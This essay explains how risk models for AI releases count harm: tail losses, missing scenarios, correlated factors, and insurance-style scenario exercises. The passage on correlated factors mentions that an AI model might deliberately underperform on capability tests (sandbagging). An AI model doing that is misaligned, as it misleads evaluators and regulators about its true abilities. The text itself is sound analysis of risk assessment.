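Governments had reported 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19 by the end of 2021. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. Excess deaths include deaths from undiagnosed infections and deaths the pandemic caused indirectly, such as when hospitals were full, minus deaths it prevented, such as those avoided because roads were emptier. The method can't cleanly separate these groups. Much of the gap between the two figures came from countries that record deaths poorly, so the gap doesn't measure indirect deaths alone.

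Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, tried to add up the whole cost to the United States.

| Loss | Cost in trillions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lost economic output | 7.6 | 47% |
| Early deaths | 4.4 | 27% |
| Long-term damage to health | 2.6 | 16% |
| Mental illness | 1.6 | 10% |

The harm figure values 625,000 deaths at $7 million each. A risk model that only multiplied deaths by a value of life would have included just this part, about a quarter of the total. At the official value of $14.2 million per life, the deaths would come to $8.9 trillion, more than the lost output.

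The estimate of deaths was too low, since more than a million Americans eventually died. The estimate of lost output was probably too high, because it relied on a ten-year forecast and the economy regained its earlier size in the first half of 2021. Counting more kinds of harm captures more of the real loss, but it also relies on forecasts that can be badly wrong. Part of the lost output came from what governments and frightened customers chose to do, so a modeller who includes it has to predict the response to a disease as well as the disease itself.

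### Losses that existing methods could add

Indirect deaths are the most promising addition to the cyber models. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compares patients at American hospitals under ransomware attack with similar patients elsewhere, and estimates that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Pooling many attacks in this way helps when the extra deaths at any one hospital are too few to distinguish from chance.

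A modeller could turn such research into another term in the formula. Suppose a release leads to 20 more successful attacks on hospitals a year, each hospital has 200 patients, and the outage raises their risk of dying from 3% to 3.5%. The result would be 20 extra deaths, valued at $284 million. If each hospital's own bill were $5 million, that would be almost three times the hospitals' combined bills. The half-point rise in mortality is the uncertain number and would need a wide range.

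Risk models could also include some of the harm from failures that spread between services. Economists can use input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how far a week without electricity would reduce production elsewhere. But the tables describe whole industries, and Change Healthcare was a single company on which much of one industry depended. Finding such companies requires a map of which firms rely on which, and regulators could ask firms for that information. Even a rough allowance for these failures would matter. If one successful attack in 100 hit a shared supplier and cost its customers $200 million, the average damage per attack would rise by $2 million, from $815,000 to about $2.8 million. Averages like this depend heavily on the rarest cases, which raise mathematical problems of their own.

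Unequal burdens need no new data about attacks, only a decision about how to count. A loss of $1,000 hurts a poor household more than a rich one, yet a sum in dollars treats them alike. The UK Treasury's *Green Book*, its manual for appraising public projects, describes weights that correct for this:

$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{median income}}{\text{household income}}\right)^{1.3}$$

A household on half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5, so a $1,000 loss to that household counts as $2,500. The exponent used to calculate the weight is partly an ethical choice, and officials who don't want to hide that choice in a total can report losses separately for each group. After the Change Healthcare attack, for instance, small practices with little cash were in far more danger than large hospital chains that lost the same share of their income.

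### Losses that resist a number

Lasting damage to institutions is much harder to estimate. NotPetya led to years of litigation over whether insurers could refuse to pay because a state had carried out the attack. In 2022, Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude certain losses from state-backed cyberattacks from their cyber policies. Companies now carry more of that risk themselves, and the bills from 2017 don't include that cost. Loss of trust in elections or public health advice is even harder to estimate. Surveys can show that trust has fallen, but researchers have no good way to measure how much one event contributed or what each lost point is worth. As with the loss of political control, it is more honest to rate these harms on a written scale than to give a dollar amount with a very wide range.

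A yearly figure for expected harm also doesn't show whether anyone can stop or repair the harm. The Change Healthcare attackers took data on about 190 million people, and a victim can't change a stolen diagnosis the way they can change a stolen password. A virus that becomes established in the population may stay permanently. Two releases can therefore have the same yearly figure even if the harm from one can be repaired and the harm from the other can't.

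Suppose a developer thinks a new model will add either $20 million or $200 million a year to cyber losses, with equal probability, and will know which after one year. The expected loss in the first year is $110 million whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers or publishes the weights. Over ten years the two choices diverge:

$$\text{own servers: } 0.5 \times (10 \times \$20\text{m}) + 0.5 \times (1 \times \$200\text{m}) = \$200\text{m}$$

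$$\text{published weights: } 0.5 \times (10 \times \$20\text{m}) + 0.5 \times (10 \times \$200\text{m}) = \$1{,}100\text{m}$$

A developer can withdraw a model after a bad first year if it runs only on the developer's own servers, but not once the weights are public. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), a paper on the development of wild land, showed more generally that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when the decision-maker expects to learn more. A modeller can estimate that value if someone can put a figure on the loss. Nobody can do that for a permanent end to free elections, so a firm prohibition is probably a better tool there than a numerical estimate.

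### How nuclear analysts model the aftermath

Nuclear safety analysts already model the harm factor in detail. A full risk assessment of a reactor has three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the core would be damaged, and Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material would then escape. Level 3 calculates the effects of that release on the people and land around the plant.

American analysts mostly use MACCS, a program that Sandia National Laboratories developed for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It takes the amount and timing of the radioactive release and calculates how the plume moves downwind, repeating the calculation for many weather sequences from local records. It then calculates the dose people receive from breathing the air and standing on contaminated ground. Emergency plans change the dose, so the analyst also enters when people leave, how fast they travel and what share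 refuse to go. The program then estimates early deaths from high doses and later deaths from cancer. For each area, it compares the cost of decontamination with the value of the property, and adds the costs of temporary housing and lost crops.

The results stay in separate units until somebody needs a single figure. The commission's 2022 guidance then uses about $5,200 for each person-rem, a dose of one rem (a unit of radiation) to one person. This is the value of a statistical life multiplied by the estimated risk of dying from that dose:

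$$\$9.0\text{ million} \times 0.00058 \approx \$5{,}200$$

Even this mature method has had large gaps. Radiation killed nobody in the weeks after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but the prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the strain of the disaster and leaving home. Some of those people had fled the tsunami rather than the reactor. A standard Level 3 calculation counts deaths from radiation but omits deaths from moving frail patients out of hospitals. An analyst who relied on it alone would tend to recommend evacuating too many people. The program's original cost model also left out most effects on the wider economy. Sandia later added an input-output model to address this.

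An AI developer could copy the sequence for a hospital attack. The model would start with the systems that stop working, then cover the patients whom ambulances take elsewhere, the crowding at neighbouring hospitals, and the time until staff restore the records. The explicit treatment of the emergency response is the most useful part to copy, because SaferAI's models do not include defenders who react. The physics does not transfer, because engineers can test the laws that govern how wind carries particles, but the spread of a computer failure depends on contracts and software that change every year.

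### Ranking with an incomplete measure

Defenders of narrow figures, including Murray and colleagues, reply that a partial measure can still rank options if everyone applies it consistently. American nuclear operators, for example, use Level 3 results to compare possible safety improvements when they apply to renew a reactor's licence, although they know the results are incomplete.

The reply is right under a condition that is easy to state. Let *m* be the harm that the model measures for an option, and *k* the number by which to multiply it to get the full harm. Option A is truly worse than option B when

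$$\frac{m_A}{m_B} > \frac{k_B}{k_A}$$

If the figures for both options leave out the same share of the harm, the right-hand side is 1 and the ranking is correct. In the opening hospital example, an open release added 2.5 times as many injuries as a release with account checks. That ranking would be wrong only if the full harm per counted injury were more than 2.5 times as great with the checks as without them, which seems unlikely because both figures describe the same kind of attack.

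Comparisons between different kinds of attack are less reliable. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards, one that would prevent $30 million a year of invoice fraud and another that would prevent $15 million a year of ransomware losses at hospitals. Counting only financial losses, the first prevents twice as much harm. But if the hospital attacks would also have killed two patients a year, including those deaths raises the second safeguard's total to $43.4 million. Fraud also causes distress, though even adding a generous 20% for that raises the first safeguard's total only to $36 million.

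As the same example showed, a limit on total harm needs more than a sound ranking. If a regulator will accept no more than $100 million of added harm a year and the model measures only a quarter of the harm, a release with a measured harm of $40 million adds $160 million. The regulator could ask for a fuller model or lower the limit on measured harm to $25 million. Lowering the limit is quicker, but it assumes that somebody knows what share of the harm the model leaves out. In the three disasters above, that share became clear only afterwards, if at all.

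## Rare extreme losses and missing scenarios

Suppose one danger kills 100 people every year, while another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million. Both have an expected harm of 100 deaths a year, so a limit on expected harm treats them as equal. Over 50 years, the steady danger kills 5,000 people. The other will most likely kill nobody but has a 0.5% chance of killing a million, far more than any health service could cope with.

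### The chance of exceeding each loss

Kaplan and Garrick recommended a risk curve, which analysts often call an exceedance curve because it gives the yearly probability of exceeding each size of loss.

| Deaths in a year | Steady danger | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 100% | 0.01% |
| More than 100 | 0% | 0.01% |
| More than 10,000 | 0% | 0.01% |
| More than 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

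Expected harm is the area under this curve:

$$E[X] = \int_0^\infty P(X > x)\,dx$$

The area for the steady danger is 100 deaths wide and has a height of 1, while the area for the catastrophe is a million deaths wide and has a height of 0.0001. The two areas are equal even though their shapes are very different.

A regulator can set a limit on the curve, such as a yearly chance of at most 1 in 100,000 that more than 10,000 people die. The steady danger meets this limit easily, while the catastrophe exceeds it tenfold. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer such a probability to an expected loss. But an event with 20,000 deaths counts the same under this limit as one with 20 million, so a regulator who cares about the difference needs limits at several death tolls.

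### When a few events make up most of the average

In a distribution with a fat tail, enormous losses are rare but far more likely than a bell curve would suggest. After the 2008 financial crisis, the economist Weitzman, in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, urged analysts of catastrophes to consider such distributions. His example was the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss above *x* is:

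$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x_{\min}$ is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail.

Suppose cyberattacks of some kind cost at least $100,000 each, with a tail exponent of 1.1. Half of them cost less than $190,000, and nine in ten cost less than about $810,000. But the mean is α/(α − 1) times the minimum, or $1.1 million, because of a few huge losses. The share of the mean that comes from losses above *x* is:

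$$\left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

For losses above $100 million, which is 1,000 times the minimum, this share is 1,000^(−0.1), or about half. Only one attack in 2,000 causes a loss that large.

| Tail exponent | Mean, in multiples of the minimum | Events above 1,000 times the minimum | Their share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 32,000 | 3% |
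| 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 in 1,000 | Undefined |

With an exponent of 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Real losses have a ceiling, since no disaster can kill more than about 8 billion people, so the true mean is finite, but it can depend heavily on the ceiling. With an exponent of 0.5 and a minimum of one death, the mean is about 2,000 deaths if the ceiling is a million and about 179,000 if it is 8 billion.

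When losses have a fat tail, the average from a short record can be misleading. With an exponent of 1.1, a record of 100 attacks has a 95% chance of containing no loss above $100 million. Records without such a loss give an average of about $550,000, half the true figure. If one attack in the record costs $200 million, it adds $2 million to the average, making the estimate more than twice the true figure. An analyst would need about 6,000 attacks for a 95% chance of seeing a loss above $100 million. Collecting that many would take 47 years at 128 successful attacks a year, the number in SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against smaller firms.

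Fitting a Pareto curve to the 100 attacks makes better use of the data but does not solve the problem. The standard error of the estimated exponent is about a tenth of its value, so an analyst could easily get an estimate anywhere from 0.9 to 1.3. The average loss is infinite at 0.9 and about $430,000 at 1.3.

### Weitzman's argument about catastrophes

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the shape of the distribution fattens the tail of any forecast, even after the analyst has learned from all the available data.

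Suppose yearly losses follow a bell curve with a known average. If the analyst also knows the spread, a loss more than five standard deviations above the average has a probability of 1 in 3.5 million. If the analyst has to estimate the spread from ten past years, the probability of a loss more than five estimated standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 3,700. It is higher because the true spread may be much larger than the estimate. More years of data reduce the difference, but the extreme tail stays fatter than a bell curve's however long the record.

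Weitzman thought that existing knowledge about climate change could not bound the total damage narrowly enough to cut off this tail. He also assumed that people dislike very large losses more than in proportion to their size. If doubling a loss makes it four times as bad, for example, the average badness of Pareto losses is finite only when the tail exponent is above 2. A danger with an exponent of 1.5 then has a finite average loss but infinite average badness, and ordinary cost–benefit analysis would justify paying almost anything to avoid it. Weitzman also concluded that fat-tailed uncertainty can easily outweigh discounting, the practice of giving future losses less weight than present ones.

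Critics object that no society would or could pay an unlimited amount to avoid even the worst outcome. Any ceiling on the amount makes the expected loss finite. Without a ceiling, the argument would imply unlimited spending on every danger with a poorly understood tail, from asteroids to engineered diseases, so it could not help anyone choose between them. Weitzman did not take the infinite expected loss literally.

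If losses have a ceiling, the expected loss is finite, but it still depends on how high the ceiling is and how fat the tail is. Anyone who reports a modest expected loss from a possible catastrophe should state the assumptions they made about both.

### Where SaferAI's method can lose the tail

The range of yearly losses from SaferAI's simulation describes uncertainty about the average loss, although it looks like an exceedance curve. If experts knew every number in the two opening examples exactly, the simulation would report 100 deaths a year for both, with no spread, and nobody could tell the steady danger from the catastrophe using that result. SaferAI makes this restriction explicit by instructing the simulated experts to give a 90% interval "not reflecting variance within a population".

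An average in principle includes rare disasters, but experts have to judge their contribution by intuition, which Murray and colleagues consider difficult. They think damage per attack is especially likely to have a fat tail. In the Pareto example, an expert who pictured a typical attack would put the damage at about $190,000, a sixth of the true average. An expert who gave the most likely value would say $100,000, because a Pareto distribution peaks at its minimum.

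The fitted curves also limit how large a loss can be. For quantities such as damage, the modellers use the PERT distribution, which has a fixed maximum. They fit this maximum to each expert's range, so it can be somewhat higher than the expert's highest plausible value, but no draw can exceed it. They chose bounded curves partly to prevent impossible estimates, but the bounds can also exclude the true value. In the earlier PERT example, damage per attack ran from $1 million to $9 million, with a mean of $3 million. A Pareto distribution with the same minimum and an exponent of 1.5 also has a mean of $3 million. But if the exponent is really 1.1, the mean is $11 million, which is above the PERT curve's $9 million maximum.

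Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that the method probably underestimates total risk when losses have a fat tail, because experts' ranges cover only the average. They recommend modelling the tail separately.

The simulated experts may worsen this problem. When the human experts considered more capable AI, the upper tail of their combined estimate became steadily heavier relative to its overall spread. The simulated experts' estimates did not show this pattern, although their spread in dollars usually grew. Eight of the nine cyber models rely entirely on simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI, so those models probably understate how uncertain the most dangerous cases are.

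#### Pathways with a probability of zero

A Bayesian network can include a "leak" term, which is the probability that something happens through a cause missing from the diagram. With two known pathways and a leak ℓ, the probability of the event is:

$$P = 1 - (1 - \ell)(1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not listed every possible path. Omitting the leak makes little difference for common events. If an intruder has a 30% chance of getting in through a deceptive email and a 20% chance through unpatched software, the chance of a break-in is 44%. A 5% leak raises it only to 47%.

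For rare events, a small leak probability can exceed the combined probability of every pathway in the diagram. Suppose a catastrophe has two known pathways, each with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, for a total of about 1 in 50,000. Adding a leak of 1 in 10,000 raises the total to about 1 in 8,300, six times as high.

Entire scenarios can also be missing. The example lists of attackers, targets and methods in SaferAI's methodology paper allow 560 combinations, while the cyber study models nine scenarios. The modellers focus on common attacks, arguing that new kinds will probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. But new kinds of attack may be few in number and still cause some of the largest losses. One of the modellers' examples was an attack by an AI agent, which stopped being hypothetical in 2026.

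*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst can assign a probability only to an event that somebody can describe, so unimagined events add nothing to the total risk estimate until someone writes them down as scenarios.

Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may therefore, in effect, give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can show that a release is too dangerous if it is already above the limit, but it can't show that a release is safe.

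### When high values coincide

Suppose attackers will make either 100 or 300 attempts a year, and either 2% or 6% of attempts will succeed, with each value equally likely. If the two factors are independent, there are four equally likely combinations, with 2, 6, 6 and 18 expected successes. The average is 8. If the high values always coincide, only 2 and 18 remain, and the average is 10:

$$0.5 \times (100 \times 0.02) + 0.5 \times (300 \times 0.06) = 10$$

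The average rises by a quarter, but the probability of the worst combination doubles, from 25% to 50%. Assuming independence therefore distorts the tail more than the average. If a high number of attempts always came with a low success rate, perhaps because mass attacks put defenders on alert, the average would fall to 6.

The effect grows quickly with the number of factors. Suppose each of ten factors is equally likely to be half or one and a half times its average. If all ten are high, their product is 58 times the product of the averages. The probability of this is about 1 in 1,000 if the factors are independent and 1 in 2 if they always move together. The expected product is 29 times as high in the second case as in the first. Real factors lie between these extremes.

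AI capabilities are likely to be correlated. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is useful for writing malicious software is probably also useful for helping that software avoid detection. They find that most current risk models nevertheless assume independence, which is rarely justified.

SaferAI's cyber models preserve some of the links between variables, partly by taking all the values in each simulated draw from one expert. But they do not measure the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, even though better odds should attract more criminals.

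Murray and colleagues identify possible errors in the capability tests as a more serious common cause. Testers may fail to draw out everything an AI model can do, or the model may deliberately perform badly (sandbagging). Either would lower the estimates in every risk model at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests missed a major ability, and that this ability would raise each of four factors by half. The harm would then be about five times as high, so the possibility adds 41% to the expected harm. An analyst who assumed a separate 10% chance for each factor would add only 22%.

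Modelling the correlation between every pair of factors would take a lot of work, since five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45. Each correlation needs an estimate, usually from experts who already struggle to estimate single factors, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the new uncertainty can defeat the purpose of adding the correlation. Adding a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill or the reliability of the tests, takes less work. With ten factors, it requires at most ten links, and experts can discuss it more easily than a table of correlations. The modeller still has to guess which shared causes matter.

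### Remedies and their costs

#### A separate model of the tail

Insurers often model the number of events and the size of each one separately. In the version that Carpenter and colleagues start from, the total loss is the sum of *N* individual losses:

$$X = Z_1 + Z_2 + \cdots + Z_N$$

Because *N* and each loss *Z* vary by chance, repeated simulation produces an exceedance curve. The distribution chosen for *Z* still has to suit the harm being modeled. One of the simplest choices is an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. With a mean of $1.1 million, it makes a loss above $100 million practically impossible, while a Pareto distribution with the same mean can give such a loss a probability of 1 in 2,000.

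A modeller could keep the ordinary average for most attacks and use a Pareto curve for the worst. Suppose each of the 128 successful ransomware attacks a year has a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting a supplier that many firms share, and that such an attack costs at least $100 million.

| Tail exponent | Average loss per supplier attack | Added to expected yearly loss | Yearly chance of a supplier loss above $1 billion |
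|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200 million | $26 million | 1 in 780 |
| 1.5 | $300 million | $38 million | 1 in 250 |
| 1.1 | $1.1 billion | $141 million | 1 in 100 |

With an exponent of 1.1, including the supplier attacks more than doubles the $102 million baseline. But these attacks happen only about once in eight years, so nobody could estimate the exponent from past attacks in time to use it. Records of other disasters could suggest a value, assuming that attacks using AI have a similar tail. A regulator should ask for all three rows, because a developer who reports only the top one is making a favourable assumption that no available record can check.

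#### Stress cases

In a stress case, analysts estimate the losses from one severe event without estimating how likely it is. In 2024, the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program required insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical costs if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce the request, which specifies the street corner, the time and the wind.

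An AI developer could calculate the harm if every factor in its risk model took its high value at once, or if one attack disabled a shared hospital supplier for two months. Emergency services could then judge whether they would cope. This avoids estimating the probability of each case, which is the hardest part, but without a probability, nobody can add the result to the expected harm or compare it with a risk threshold. The choice of case can also decide the outcome, because a developer could pass by choosing a mild one and an opponent could block any release by describing one that is terrible enough.

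#### Several models, and an allowance for the unknown

Jackson and colleagues suggest running several risk models with different structures. If the results diverge, the differences show which assumptions matter most. Agreement provides only limited reassurance, because models that omit the same scenario can agree and all be wrong. Weather forecasters can give more weight to models with a good record, but models of AI catastrophes have no comparable record. Building several models also requires more work from experts, who are scarce.

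A modeller can also give unknown pathways an explicit probability, either as a leak term or as the extra row that Kaplan and Garrick proposed. The modeller can estimate it roughly from past surprises. Suppose a review finds that a list of scenarios written in advance would have covered 15 of the last 20 major cyber losses. The modeller could then multiply the modelled harm by 20/15, which increases it by a third. But this assumes that future surprises will resemble past ones, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

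A large allowance can also use up much of the risk limit before anyone has tested the AI model. If a regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, an allowance of 1 in 20,000 takes up half of it. An allowance that is the same for every release also can't help a developer choose between them. It would make more sense to set a higher one for published weights, because a developer can't withdraw them after somebody finds an unforeseen use. How much higher is a matter of judgement, but a regulator can dispute a stated number, whereas an allowance set to zero is easy to miss.

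## Checking the numbers against written accounts of a catastrophe

A scenario narrative is a detailed written account of one possible catastrophe, from its cause to its effects. Its writers don't need to assign probabilities, but they have to make each event follow from the one before. Doing this can expose mistakes that are easy to miss when a model simply multiplies factors together.

Suppose a simulation of ransomware in a country with 1,200 hospitals includes some draws with 2,400 successful attacks a year, each costing $5 million. The $12 billion total looks like an ordinary extreme value, but anyone writing an account of that year has to explain why criminals break into the average hospital twice, why the second attack costs as much as the first, and why nobody fixed the backups in between. Without a believable explanation, the modeller should limit the number of attacks or let the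 damage per attack fall as attacks multiply.

Describing an ordinary week can test a single factor in the same way. SaferAI's ransomware model assumes 200 attempts a year per group, although records of successful attacks imply about 550. At 550, a group starts more than ten attacks a week, and about six get past the first stage and need further work. At 200, it starts about four and continues with two. A police investigator who has read such a group's messages could probably say which week is more realistic, but might have no opinion about a yearly total.

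Writing a narrative is an especially good way to find consequences that a risk model omits. A modeller can enter $5 million per attack without working out what the attack causes, but a writer has to decide where the ambulances go when the hospital turns them away. A believable story that the model doesn't cover shows that it is missing a scenario. Failing to find such a story is less reliable evidence that the model is complete, because the writer may not have imagined the right one.

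### The terrorism insurance data call

Since 2017, the US Treasury has used fictional attacks to estimate insurers' losses from terrorism. A law passed after the September 11 attacks requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and the federal government to share the largest losses. The *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024), from the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, explains that insurers normally predict losses from past claims, but terrorism has produced too few. The office therefore describes an imaginary attack in its yearly request for data, the "data call", and asks insurers what they would have to pay. The scenario changes each year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

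The 2024 data call used the Atlanta attack from the previous section. Because the scenario specifies the hour and the boundary of the contaminated area, an insurer can list the buildings it covers inside the boundary and estimate how many insured employees would be at work that weekday morning. If the Treasury had asked only what a radioactive attack on an American city would cost, one insurer might have assumed Manhattan and another a suburb of Denver, and their answers would not have added up to a meaningful total.

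The insurers' estimates for Atlanta add up to about $10.1 billion. The government would pay about $4.5 billion of that and later recover it through a surcharge on commercial policies. More than half of the total, $5.8 billion, would fall on captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. Captives appear to write only about a tenth of the business that the program covers, based on premium figures in the same report. Each insurer knew only its own estimate, so this concentration became visible only when the Federal Insurance Office combined them.

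The 2026 scenario combines an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider, a company that runs other firms' software and stores their data. In the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), officials also fix the speed of recovery. A quarter of the service returns after 18 hours, another quarter after 36, another after 72 and the last after 168. The average outage is therefore:

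$$\frac{18 + 36 + 72 + 168}{4} = 73.5 \text{ hours}$$

Insurers can estimate their customers' losses from a three-day cloud outage without knowing how to repair a data centre. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) reports insurers' estimates totalling about $14.6 billion, of which nearly $13 billion is cyber losses. The total for the previous year's scenario, an attack on Newark, was only $1.5 billion, so the choice of scenario changed the total almost tenfold.

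#### What the form excludes

The form measures what certain insurers would pay, which is much less than what the attack would cost.

| Loss | Included? |
|---|---|
| Damage to insured commercial property | Yes |
| Income that insured businesses lose | Yes |
| Injuries to insured workers | Yes, but only medical costs in the Atlanta scenario |
| Lawsuits against businesses | No |
| Ransom and regulatory fines | No (Virginia scenario) |
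| Damage to homes, and injuries to people who are not insured workers | No |
| Losses of businesses without terrorism cover | No |
| Claims on small insurers | No |

The Federal Insurance Office leaves out lawsuits because insurers can't reasonably predict who would sue whom after a terrorist attack. Such claims made up about 12% of insured losses from the September 11 attacks. The same share would add about $1.4 billion to the Atlanta total. Many property policies also exclude radioactive contamination, so a building ruined by it can add nothing to the total.

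Some of the instructions push the total up. In the Virginia scenario, insurers must assume that exclusions for critical infrastructure don't apply, although real insurers would probably dispute this in court. The U.S. Treasury also lets each insurer choose the cloud provider whose failure would cost it most. Suppose one insurer would lose $100 million if provider X failed and $20 million if provider Y failed, while a second would lose $30 million from X and $90 million from Y. Each reports its larger loss, for a total of $190 million. Comparing that total with the written account reveals the error, because only one provider fails in the account and the combined loss would be either $130 million or $110 million. If many insurers chose different providers, the published total of $14.6 billion combines losses that could not all occur in the same event.

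The form doesn't cover likelihood, so the Federal Insurance Office studies it with a separate modelling tool, which simulates cyberattacks thousands of times and produces an exceedance curve.

### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* proposes a repeated version of this exercise for AI catastrophes, with a question about likelihood added. Carpenter and colleagues describe a cycle:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurance firm, writes a narrative of one AI catastrophe.
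2. A separate community of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real catastrophes and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the imagined and real events into a new overall estimate.
5. The agency publishes the narrative and the estimate, then writes another narrative.

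A narrative must describe a sequence of events, the people, machines or natural forces that caused each one, and the circumstances. To make it useful for prevention, Carpenter and colleagues also want it to include at least one earlier choice that would have averted the catastrophe. In a story about a long hospital outage, that choice might be for a software supplier to keep its backups on a separate network. The supplier can learn what to fix from this story even if the underwriters' figures turn out to be poor.

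The paper divides events into three classes: observed, imagined and not yet imagined. The cycle is meant to shrink the third class, labelled *solus Deus scit* ("God alone knows"). Events move only towards the observed class. For example, the collapse of a national claims processor became an observed event when criminals attacked Change Healthcare in 2024. The mathematics assumes that nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it, and that the written record contains everything an underwriter needs.

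The paper represents losses over time as a slow trend with small random movements, interrupted by sudden jumps, which are the catastrophes. Each kind of catastrophe has an average frequency, λ, and an average loss, ξ. The procedure deliberately ignores the slow trend, so the estimate would never include a gradual rise in petty fraud, however much it eventually cost.

#### Compared with history alone

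Carpenter and colleagues compare their procedure with an analyst who relies on past events and notices only a share, π, of the imagined risk. For each kind of catastrophe, that analyst's estimate is too low by:

$$(1 - \pi) \times \lambda \times \xi$$

Suppose past kinds of catastrophe cost an average of $50 million a year, and underwriters have assessed three imagined ones.

| Imagined catastrophe | Estimated frequency | Average loss | Expected yearly loss |
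|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of a shared hospital supplier | Once in 200 years | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Long regional power cut | Once in 500 years | $20 billion | $40 million |
| Failure of a large cloud provider | Once in 1,000 years | $60 billion | $60 million |

The full estimate is $200 million a year. An analyst who notices only a fifth of the imagined risk estimates $80 million, and also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year, because the imagined events are the largest. The advantage of speculation is greatest in the early rounds and shrinks if other people gradually notice the same dangers.

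This result follows largely from the choice of benchmark. The analyst's error is the distance from the underwriters' estimate, and nobody knows whether that estimate is right. Suppose the underwriters overstated the frequency of all three events threefold. The true total is then $100 million, so the analyst who mostly ignored the stories is $20 million too low, while the underwriters are $100 million too high. The paper allows for mistakes in the estimated losses but assumes that they average zero, so they add noise without pushing the result up or down. It similarly assumes that detail reduces the noise without changing the average.

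### The danger of a good story

There is experimental evidence against the assumption about detail. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been a politically active student and cared about discrimination. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of respondents chose the second answer. It can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller:

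$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A) \leq P(A)$$

Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Some later researchers attribute part of it to the wording, since people sometimes use "probable" to mean "plausible". If they are right, an agency that sends stories to underwriters and asks how probable they are may get back judgments of how plausible they are.

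Another of their experiments is closer to an underwriter's work. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group of professionals how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended. The geometric means of the estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. Adding a cause more than tripled the average estimate, although a suspension with an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

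A catastrophe narrative adds many details to a basic event. If it adds five, and each has a 50% chance given the event and the details before it, the full story is only 1/32 as likely as the event alone. A reader may well find the full story more likely, because each detail helps to explain the next.

#### Whether separate groups solve it

Carpenter and colleagues worry about a related problem, which they call hyperanxiety. If both the writers and the underwriters are too frightened of a particular catastrophe, their inflated estimate can push the total past a "red line" at which a regulator would delay or prohibit the technology. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute the inflated one. Separate underwriters who are calmer than the writers can read the same story and assign it a frequency close to zero.

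Separating the writers from the forecasters should help with some sources of error. People who have spent a month on a story may be attached to it, and an agency whose budget depends on public alarm has a reason to exaggerate. But the forecasters of 1982 had not written the story about Poland, and its detail still misled them. The argument for calm underwriters also assumes that they make smaller errors about larger calamities, which the paper does not test. Nor does the paper show that the two groups are independent, though it presumes they are.

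Changing the questions is more promising. Tversky and Kahneman found that about 65% of respondents made the mistake when asked what percentage of men in a health survey fitted each description, but only about 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each one. An agency could ask underwriters to imagine 10,000 years like the next one and estimate in how many a shared hospital supplier fails, and then in how many of those years it fails as the story describes.

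The agency could do better by using the story only to estimate the loss, and a broader class of events to estimate the likelihood. For an attack, the useful number is the probability of any attack with roughly the same effects, because the probability of one on a particular street corner at a particular hour is practically zero. The classes must not overlap. If three stories describe variants of one supplier failure, and underwriters give each the 1% probability of the whole class, the agency will count the same danger three times. Giving each exact story its own tiny probability would be correct, but the agency would then miss the variants that nobody wrote down.

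The terrorism program's existing data call covers only losses, so it avoids the conjunction fallacy, which distorts judgments of likelihood. Judging likelihood is the part of dark speculation for which the program provides no experience.

#### Other costs of writing things down

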